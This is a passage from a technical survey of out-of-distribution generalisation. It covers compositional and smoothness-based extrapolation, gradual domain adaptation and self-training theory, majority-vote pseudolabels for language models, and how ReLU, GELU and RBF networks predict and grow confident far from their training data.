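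Dong and Ma's results concern numerical predictions, but Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version for classifiers in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), using the Waterbirds photographs as a running example. The source contains land birds on both backgrounds but water birds only on water, and the target also includes water birds on land. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability density, given the bird and the background, is the sum of a term for the bird, a term for the background and a constant. The missing combination then follows from the same arithmetic as the storm score, by taking land bird on land, subtracting land bird on water and adding water bird on water.

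Their method extends to every combination that we can write as a weighted sum of seen combinations, with weights that add up to one and may be negative. They prove that no guarantee is possible beyond this set. An ordinary classifier trained to predict bird and background together gives the missing combination a probability of zero, so they train one score per attribute value and correct the result for the new mix of combinations. The method needs every bird type and every background to occur in training, and each combination to produce the same kinds of image in source and target. Their theory also assumes that any combination could produce any image, so strictly speaking the unseen region consists of combinations, not images.

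### When features interact

Additivity is implausible in some of the cases where people most want to predict combinations. Suppose a measurement is 1 without any drug and 2 with either of two drugs alone. With both drugs, it would be 3 if the effects add and 4 if they multiply. Average responses to single drugs can't distinguish these possibilities.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that the spread of the responses can reveal how features combine. Their model adds a function of each feature to interaction terms of the form $g(\beta^\top x + \text{noise})$, where $g$ is nonlinear. In a drug experiment where $g$ is the exponential function, a drug that doubles the typical response also doubles the spread around it, whereas the spread would stay the same if the effects were additive and the noise were added afterward. The noise inside $g$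 also pushes its argument beyond the range that single drugs reach, so the training data provide information about $g$ there. Under their assumptions, data that vary one feature at a time determine the responses to all combinations of the values seen.

This replaces an assumption about interactions with one about noise. The total interaction must rise or fall steadily with the noise, and the result fails for ordinary noise added at the end. Šola and colleagues note that their neural-network implementation doesn't enforce all the conditions of the theory. They usually use a single interaction term. The method seems to tolerate a wrong number of terms, but they say that single-feature training data can't easily show this, so it has to be tested on actual combinations.

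### Smooth functions

Strong smoothness can also connect an unseen region to the training data. A function is *holomorphic* if it has a derivative with respect to complex numbers, which makes it equal to a power series around every point. Its values on a short interval then determine it everywhere we can extend it. If we flipped such a function only inside an unseen region, it would no longer be holomorphic.

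In practice, small errors grow quickly outside the training range. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) explain this for polynomials of degree $n$ fitted between −1 and 1 and used between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. Let $\zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$, and let $\rho$ be the size of the largest ellipse around the training interval, in the complex plane, inside which the function being fitted is holomorphic. The error from using a polynomial is then of order $n(\zeta/\rho)^n$, while errors in the fit can grow by a factor of up to $n\zeta^n$.

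For example, the function $1/(1+x^2)$ is smooth on the whole real line but infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm i$, so $\rho$ is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. The polynomial error shrinks only if $\zeta < \rho$, so $\omega$ must be below 1.41. At $\omega = 1.25$, $\zeta$ is 2, and reducing $n(\zeta/\rho)^n$ to about 2% takes a polynomial of degree 40. Errors in the fit could then grow by a factor of up to 44 trillion. A lower degree avoids this instability, but the error falls much more slowly.

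Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is possible for functions of many variables. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can have any distribution inside a larger box that reaches from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$ in variable $i$. A number $b_i$ measures how rough the function is in that variable, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed budget that, together with the $b_i$, defines the region where the function is holomorphic. For some $p$ between 0 and 1, the $b_i$ must decay fast enough and satisfy

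$$\sum_i b_i\left(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p - 1} - 1\right) < \varepsilon .$$

With $m$ noiseless training examples, the largest error in the box then falls like $m^{1-1/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a box that reaches 1.25 in every variable, the error falls like $1/\sqrt{m}$ only if the $b_i$ add up to less than $\varepsilon/3$, and like $1/m$ only if they add up to less than $\varepsilon/7$. If the box reaches 2, even the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate requires a sum below about $\varepsilon/13$. The achievable error therefore depends on the smoothness of the function and the size of the test region. If later variables matter less and less, the box can grow without limit in those variables.

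In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, the error on distant test inputs kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than on familiar inputs. The theorems for neural networks apply to specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials, and Adcock and colleagues say these networks differ considerably from the ones people use.

Training data can't confirm that a function is holomorphic over a large enough region. Even a holomorphic function can diverge from the expected one. For example, $\sin x$ and the polynomial that Aguilar and colleagues compared with it diverge, although both are holomorphic everywhere. The theorem deals with such cases by limiting how large the function can get beyond the training range, which is another assumption about the unseen region.

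The result also doesn't carry over easily to classifiers. A label that is always 0 or 1 can't be a holomorphic function of the input unless it is constant. We could assume that the label probability $\eta$ is holomorphic, but then each observed label is a very noisy measurement of it. The theorem's noise term is of order $\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}/\log^2 m$, where $e_i$ is the error in example $i$. If labels typically differ from $\eta$ by 0.3, this term is about 1.6 for a million examples, ignoring constant factors, and it keeps growing with $m$. Since a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, the bound gives no information. However, the bound allows for adversarial noise, so random label noise may do less harm than this suggests.

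## Can unlabelled examples carry labels across a gap?

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies a label from a labelled example to a new input in one step. If there are unlabelled inputs between the two, we can instead copy the label from one input to the next in many shorter steps. This differs from the use of unlabelled inputs above, where they helped to choose a feature map.

Suppose class A has a labelled example at 0 on a line, class B has one at 10, and there are unlabelled inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The input at 7 is three away from B and seven away from A, so 1-NN labels it B. If labels instead spread only between inputs at most 1 apart, the input at 1 gets the label A from 0, the input at 2 gets it from 1, and after seven steps the input at 7 is labelled A too. B's label doesn't spread, because the closest unlabelled input is three away.

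The chain gives the right labels if any two inputs with different labels, seen or unseen, are more than 1 apart. Each step then joins two inputs with the same label, however long the chain is. But we can't confirm this assumption from the unlabelled inputs. If the true boundary is between 3 and 4, the chain mislabels the inputs from 4 to 7, while direct 1-NN labels the input at 7 correctly.

If we add unlabelled inputs at 8 and 9, unit steps connect A to B, so two neighbouring inputs must have different labels, and the assumption is false. If both labels spread at the same speed, they meet at 5, and the input at 7 gets the label B again. If A spreads first, it reaches 9, and the input at 7 gets the label A. The chain no longer determines the label, because every place to cut it is equally good. If inputs were much rarer between 7 and 10 than elsewhere, we might prefer to cut there, but we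 would also have to assume that class boundaries run through sparse regions.

### Self-training on a gradual shift

*Self-training* makes such steps with a trained model, which labels some unlabelled inputs. A new model then trains on these *pseudolabels* as if they were correct. *Gradual domain adaptation* repeats this along a sequence of unlabelled datasets, called intermediate domains, that lead from the source to the target.

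For example, suppose class A is at 0 and class B at 4, the source classifier's threshold is at 2, and both classes move right by 1.5 per step. After three steps they are at 4.5 and 8.5, so the source classifier labels everything B, and retraining on those labels doesn't help. But after the first step the classes are at 1.5 and 5.5, and the source classifier still labels both correctly. Retraining on those labels with the widest margin moves the threshold to 3.5, which still separates the classes at their next positions, 3 and 7. By retraining after every step, the classifier can keep following the classes for any number of steps.

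Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first error bound for this method. They consider linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $R$, which try to keep a distance of $1/R$ between their boundary and the data. The theorem assumes that:

- In every domain, some such classifier separates the classes at this distance with few exceptions.
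- From one domain to the next, we can match up the inputs of each class so that none moves further than $s$, with $s < 1/R$.
- The share of each class stays the same.

Each step must be shorter than $1/R$, which is half the margin between the classes, as in the half-margin argument for 1-NN. The steps can add up to any total distance. The theorem also holds without covariate shift, since it allows the best classifier to differ from domain to domain.

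Let $L_0$ be the loss on the source, which counts errors and, in part, correctly labelled inputs too close to the boundary. With $n$ unlabelled inputs per domain, the loss after $T$ steps is at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{1 - sR}\right)^{T+1}\left(L_0 + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\right),$$

ignoring a slowly growing term in $T$. If the classes are perfectly separable and data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero. Otherwise the bound grows exponentially. When $s$ is half its limit, the factor is 4, so a source loss of 0.1% gives a bound of 26% after three steps and over 100% after four, even with unlimited data. Taking smaller steps helps only so much, because the factor never drops below 2. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, roughly doubling every two steps until it reaches one half.

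Direct adaptation can do even worse. In another of their examples, the source classifier has zero loss on the source but mislabels the entire target after two steps, and self-training directly on the target doesn't correct the errors.

### Rotating digits and school portraits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits. The labelled images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the network couldn't follow a single image as it turned. They also tested the method on classifying gender in American school portraits. The labelled photographs date from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled ones in between. The table gives accuracy on the target.

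| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods use the same unlabelled images, so most of the gain on the digits comes from using those images in order. On the portraits the gain is smaller, and accuracy remains well below the 98% that the source model reaches on photographs from the years it was trained on.

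The intermediate images also have to lie between the source and the target. In another experiment, the intermediate domains were mixtures of source and target images, with a gradually rising share of target images. Successive domains had similar distributions in one sense, but no digit was at an intermediate angle. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, about the same as direct self-training.

Training a model on its own labels also depends on regularization, here a limit on the weights, and on using definite labels instead of probabilities. Without regularization, the model already fits its pseudolabels perfectly, so training need not change it. The same is true if it trains on its own probabilities. In a separate set of runs on the digits, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and using probabilities lowered it to 44.1%.

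### A bound that grows linearly

In practice, a moderately large number of steps often works well, which is hard to square with an exponential bound. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of the form

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the losses on source and target, and $\Delta$ is the average distance between successive domains. This is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we have to move one distribution's examples, labels included, to obtain the other. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from source to target. It is smallest when the intermediate domains lie along the shortest route. For a path of fixed length, the second term grows with the number of steps and the last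 one shrinks, so some number of steps is best. In experiments on four datasets, the target error indeed fell at first and then rose as the number of steps increased.

However, the bound doesn't show that adaptation helps. By a lemma in the same paper, any classifier's loss differs between two distributions by at most a multiple of the distance between them. The unadapted source classifier's target loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon_0$ plus a multiple of the direct distance from source to target. By the triangle inequality, this distance is never longer than the path, so the unadapted classifier has a guarantee at least as good, up to constants. The evidence for gradual adaptation comes from the experiments and from Kumar and colleagues' examples, in which the unadapted classifier fails completely.

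Even one intermediate domain can help. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) used digits at 0 degrees as the source and digits at 60 degrees as the target, and varied the angle of a single intermediate domain. Accuracy was highest when that angle was near 30 degrees and only slightly lower at other angles. Adapting directly from source to target, without the intermediate domain, was less accurate.

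*Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) points out that nobody has collected the intermediate data in many applications, and creates an intermediate domain by editing random patches of source images. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) discusses other ways to generate the missing states, and notes that the path gets longer if the generated states stray from the best route. Generated states also reflect assumptions built into the generator about what lies between source and target.

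### How correct labels can outvote wrong ones

Self-training often produces a model that is more accurate than the pseudolabels it learned from, even though the exponential bound allows for every step to multiply the errors in those labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains this improvement with the *expansion* assumption, which requires every small group of inputs in a class to have many neighbours in the same class.

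To define neighbours, they start from small changes to an input, such as crops, colour changes and slight perturbations. Two inputs are neighbours if some changed version of one is also a changed version of the other. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of inputs in class $i$, and let $N(V)$ be the set of all neighbours of inputs in a set $V$. The class satisfies expansion with constants $a$ and $c > 1$ if

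$$P_i(N(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a.$$

They also assume *separation*, which means that an input and its changed versions almost always have the same correct label. Let $\mu$ be an upper bound on the share of inputs for which the labels differ.

If the pseudolabels are wrong on 10% of a class and $c = 6$, the neighbourhood of the wrong inputs covers at least 60% of the class. At most 10% of the class has wrong labels, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 50%. Suppose a classifier is trained to fit the pseudolabels while giving neighbours the same label. To keep the wrong label on the 10%, it would have to give that label to their neighbours too, and so disagree with the pseudolabels on at least half the class. If it corrects the 10%, it disagrees with the pseudolabels only there, so the correct labels are the better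 fit.

The general theorem requires the pseudolabels to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and $c$ to be above 3. The error of the new classifier is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{pseudo}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu ,$$

where $c$ also may not exceed one divided by the largest share of wrong pseudolabels in any class. In the example, an error of 10% falls to at most 4%, plus $2.4\mu$.

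Expansion concerns the whole distribution, including images that nobody has collected. Images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour method would need an enormous sample to form a chain. Using an image generator, Wei and colleagues found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among all the images the generator could produce, but the nearest ones in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. A neural network doesn't need the missing images if being consistent around its training inputs also makes it consistent between them. Wei and colleagues make this precise with sample-size bounds for networks that separate the classes by a wide enough margin.

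### When the source model is wrong on the target

This theorem still assumes a source model that labels most of the target correctly. In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) remove that assumption. They divide the data into subpopulations, each with a source part, a target part and a single correct label. In a subpopulation labelled "dog", the source part might be poodles eating dog food and the target part labradors eating meat. Expansion must hold within each subpopulation, across both parts.

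The source model may be wrong on every target input. On the source part of each subpopulation, it only has to give the correct label more often than any other label, by at least $\tau$. A new classifier then agrees with the source model as often as possible on the source, while changing its label between neighbours on at most a share $\mu$ of all inputs. Its target error is at most

$$\max\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\, 3\right)\frac{8r\mu}{\tau},$$

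where $r$ is the largest factor by which any subpopulation is more common in the target than in the source. With $c = 2$, $r = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1\%$, this is 4.8%.

A rule that flips every label in the unseen region now violates the assumptions, because neighbours on either side of the region's edge would have different labels. But if no source input has a neighbour in the target part, expansion fails, and both rules remain possible. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by adding a third, unlabelled dataset that connects the two parts, as the inputs from 1 to 6 connect 0 to 7 on the line.

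They tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a set of photographs in 30 broad classes, where source and target contain different subclasses. Training on source labels alone gave 56.7% accuracy on the target. FixMatch, which trains a classifier to give mildly and strongly altered versions of an image the same label, reached 72.6%. The better of two methods that make source and target features hard to tell apart reached 64.0%. All the methods started from the same pretrained features. The result supports label propagation but doesn't confirm expansion, which we can't check from a sample.

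*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the same argument to inputs without a pseudolabel. A model can label these inputs correctly if they have enough correctly pseudolabelled neighbours.

### Connectivity in contrastive pretraining

*Contrastive pretraining* uses neighbours without labels. It trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features, and versions of different images dissimilar ones. A classifier then learns from the features of labelled source examples. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains when this classifier works on the target.

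Their example has clocks and butterflies, with labelled sketches as the source and unlabelled photographs as the target. The connectivity between two kinds of image is the probability that random alterations of one original produce both. Let $\rho$ be the connectivity of images that share both class and domain, $\alpha$ that of images that share only class, $\beta$ that of images that share only domain, and $\gamma$ that of images that share neither. The features can vary in three ways, and the pretraining favours those with the highest strength, given by the eigenvalues of the connectivity matrix.

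| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ |

Suppose the network can keep only two of these directions. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$, it drops the mixed direction. The classifier trained on sketches must then use the class direction, which is also right for photographs. If $\alpha < \gamma < \beta$, the network drops the class direction. The mixed direction still separates clock sketches from butterfly sketches, but its signs are reversed for photographs, so the classifier mislabels every photograph. Source accuracy is perfect in both cases. For many classes and random connections, Shen and colleagues prove that the target error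 approaches zero as the number of images grows, provided $\rho$ is larger than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both are larger than $\gamma$.

Photographs and sketches can remain far apart in this feature space. The good feature maps discussed earlier had to bring every target input close to the source, but here class and domain only need to vary in different directions. On DomainNet, a benchmark of photographs, sketches and other styles, a classifier could tell the domains apart from the contrastive features with only 8% error. Target accuracy was still 44.9%, compared with 45.8% for the best method that tries to make the domains indistinguishable and 37.7% for training on source labels with the same image alterations.

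Shen and colleagues estimated connectivity by measuring how often a classifier confuses altered images of two kinds. The condition held on both datasets they checked, but the difference was small in DomainNet's raw images, with 27.4% confusion for the same class across domains and 25.1% when both class and domain differed. A formula based on $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$, with two fitted parameters, explained 78% of the variation in accuracy over 12 pairs of domains. They also tested the role of connectivity more directly by removing the images that connect the domains. When they pretrained only on images whose domain was easiest to recognise, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

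*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. It found that CLIP needs a variety of domains in its training data to generalise to a new one. Even with that variety, CLIP can do worse on a new pairing of a known domain and class than on an entirely new domain.

### When wrong labels multiply

Language models can also train on their own answers to progressively harder problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) used this method on arithmetic, string and maze tasks, and the models learned to solve problems far outside the original training data. But without filtering of the generated answers, the method failed on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze, because errors accumulated from one round to the next.

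A common way to create pseudolabels for reasoning problems is a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more frequent, so it wins the next vote by more. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder questions, where the model most needs to improve.

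*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems. Nearly all of those answers were wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so agreement would have been a misleading measure of progress.

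One remedy is to keep the pseudolabels fixed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used the original model's majority votes as labels throughout training, which was much more stable than updating the labels and performed about as well. Fixed labels break the feedback loop, but they also give up the advantage of gradual adaptation, in which each model labels only inputs slightly beyond those it has learned from. Other safeguards filter uncertain labels or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The reward still depends on the model's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

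A high error rate doesn't always lead to collapse. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it matters more whether errors on different questions push the model in the same direction. If they don't, their effects cancel out over a large batch of questions, however many labels are wrong. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement error, at every stage of training they examined. Training on true labels still led to higher accuracy in the end.

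## What do neural networks predict far from their training data?

The guarantees so far all require assumptions about the unseen region. Most neural networks get standard training on labelled source examples, with no such assumption built in. How they label inputs from an unseen region depends on the inductive bias of their architecture and training procedure.

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the *bias*) and applies a fixed *activation function*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (*ReLU*), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer returns a *score* for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. *Gradient descent* trains the network by repeatedly changing all weights and biases slightly in the direction that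 most reduces the loss on the training examples.

### Straight lines outside the training range

Suppose the input is a single number and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit's output is flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. The score is a weighted sum of these outputs, so its graph is made of straight segments. Beyond the outermost breakpoint on each side, the graph is a single straight line.

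The same holds for deeper networks and more dimensions. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region, each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the ray changes regions only finitely many times.

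This argument gives no indication of how far out the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer and one output layer. They assume squared loss and the *neural tangent kernel regime*, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions, training is equivalent to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, which makes the result possible to calculate. For any direction $v$ and any step $h > 0$,

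$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\beta_v$ is a constant slope for that direction. The difference from $\beta_v$ shrinks at the rate $O(1/t)$, so going ten times as far out reduces the bound on it to a tenth.

Xu and colleagues also tested finite networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range and always found an $R^2$ above 0.99, so the lines explained more than 99% of the variation. So in practice, predictions become almost straight a short distance outside the data. As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the features, which is linear along every ray from the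 origin, though not overall.

Even when the target is linear, correct extrapolation depends on where the training data lie. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same regime, the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the source support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some features were always positive in training or one feature was constant. Ordinary linear regression can learn the function from positive values alone because a line has the same slope everywhere. A ReLU network can have a slope of 2 for positive inputs and 5 for negative ones, so it needs data on both sides.

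### Labels along a ray

With two classes, the label depends on the sign of the difference between their scores. After a ray enters its last region, this difference is $a + bt$, where $t$ is the distance along the ray. The difference therefore changes sign at most once more, and after that the label stays the same, whatever the correct labels are.

For example, suppose a network learns to label hours as day or night from the first three days of a record, and its only input is the number of hours since the start. If its scores are linear in that input after hour 72, it can switch labels at most once more and then gives every later hour the same label, which is wrong about half the time. 1-NN has the same problem, because the last training hour is the nearest neighbour of every later one. Replacing the input with circular coordinates that repeat every 24 hours would remove the problem.

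A fixed label can also be right if the ray crosses all the true class boundaries within the training range, because the correct label beyond that range is then constant and the network only needs to continue it. In the earlier temperature example, the coldest training inputs are "comfortable", so the true boundary on the cold side lies outside the training range. If the network's score for "comfortable" relative to "uncomfortable" is still rising as the temperature falls below 0, and there is no breakpoint between 0 and −1,000, the network labels both −10 and −1,000 "comfortable".

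Breakpoints outside the training range can also cause errors. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a network with six hidden ReLU units on the line $y = 2x + 1$, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six units had their breakpoints inside this range, the error on test inputs fell steadily. When one unit started with its breakpoint at 2, it returned 0 on every training input, so gradient descent never changed its weights. Beyond 2 the unit switched on with its initial weights, which put a bend in the predictions that did not come from the data, and the test error stayed higher.

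### Other activation functions

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared three activation functions by training networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly and departed from the parabola just outside it. The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent at each end of the range. On the right, the tangent is $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. The sigmoid function is flat at both ends, so the sigmoid network levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

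Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. A GELU unit computes $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The output grows like $x$ for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually diverges on both sides, even though a single unit flattens on one.

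The reason is that a network normally contains units with positive input weights, which grow to the right, and units with negative input weights, which grow to the left. The simplest case is a pair of units with opposite weights:

$$x\Phi(x) + (-x)\Phi(-x) = x\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(-x)\big) \approx |x| \quad \text{for large } |x|.$$

In the network of 64 units, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far from the training data, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. Across widths from 4 to 128 units, 14 of 15 trained networks diverged on both sides. The exception fitted poorly and had only positive input weights after training, so its output flattened on the left. These are small networks with a single input, but the arithmetic of the two units shows that switching from ReLU to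 GELU doesn't by itself prevent divergence.

Changing the activation function affects predicted labels less than predicted numbers. If the difference between two class scores levels off along a ray, its sign eventually stops changing, unless the difference levels off at exactly zero. Sigmoid and GELU networks of this kind therefore also eventually assign a single label along almost every ray.

A network can extrapolate correctly if its architecture continues past the training data the way the true function does. Rocha and colleagues give the example of $|x|$, whose two straight lines a ReLU network can continue indefinitely if the corner lies in the training range. The same architecture can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't produce the other 47 if the training data contain only three. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units extrapolated the tanh function if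 the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. With quadratic units, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking quadratic layers produces polynomials of higher degree.

Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why some graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph, can handle graphs much larger than those in training. For instance, the length of the shortest path to a node is the minimum over sums of distances. If the architecture computes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Someone has to know beforehand that the minimum is the right operation, as they did with the period of the circular coordinates.

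### Why confidence grows with distance

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}},$$

and the largest of these probabilities is the network's *confidence*. Hein and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network and almost any input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The theorem requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

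The proof uses the fact that in the last linear region along the ray, each class's score grows at a constant rate. The score that grows fastest increases its lead over the others in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns a large lead into near certainty. Suppose the scores of two classes are $0.3t$ and $0.1t$ at distance $t$. At $t = 10$ the lead is 2 and the confidence is 88%. At $t = 50$ the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The training data provide no more evidence for the label at 50 than at 10, since all the examples may lie within a distance of 1.

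In the temperature example, the network would so become increasingly certain of the label "comfortable" as the temperature fell. A common method for reducing overconfidence divides all scores by a fixed number, called the *temperature* of the softmax. This doesn't help here, because the network still reaches the same confidence at a greater distance. If the scores are divided by 5, it reaches 99.995% confidence at $t = 250$ instead of $t = 50$.

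Some other classifiers do become uncertain far away. In a *radial basis function (RBF) network*, every training example $x_l$ contributes $\alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$ to the score of class $k$. All contributions vanish with distance, so the scores become equal and the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the nearest training example is at a distance $r$ with

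$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. With $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and ten classes, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the nearest example is more than about 2.2 away. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to find neural networks with a similar guarantee.

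### Drift towards a constant guess

Photographs can't move away from the origin without limit, because each pixel value lies between black and white. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied unfamiliar inputs of this bounded kind and found a different pattern. The more the inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to one constant, the *optimal constant solution*. This is the best guess for someone who never sees the input:

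$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels. For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the constant guess is the share of each class in the training set. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 10%. For squared error it is the average label.

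Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. In some, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on corrupted versions, sketches, artistic renditions or new subclasses of the same objects. Others tested networks on images of skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces or Amazon reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. Their *OOD score* is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The discrepancy in domain adaptation theory uses the same idea. As the OOD score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant guess. This happened with both convolutional networks and transformers, and with three different losses.

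Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set can get a high OOD score just because it contains a narrow selection of familiar inputs. To strengthen the shift in the Amazon data, they kept only reviews the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection probably accounts for part of the drift on that dataset.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. A large variance is the best constant guess for someone who can't see the input. If all outputs shrank towards zero, that could explain the drift in classifiers, because equal scores give equal probabilities, but it wouldn't explain the rise in variance.

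### How the features shrink

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers respond to their input features. Training tunes each layer's weights to the directions in which the features of familiar inputs vary. For example, if a layer passes on only the first of two features, a familiar input with features (5, 1) produces a signal of 5, while an unfamiliar one with features (1, 5) produces a signal of 1, although both feature vectors have the same length. Such losses add up over several layers, until the output is determined mostly by the biases, which don't depend on the input.

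Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks fit this account. As rotation or noise increased, a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the next layer's weights, and the signals in the later layers weakened. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, the output computed from the remaining biases closely matched the constant guess.

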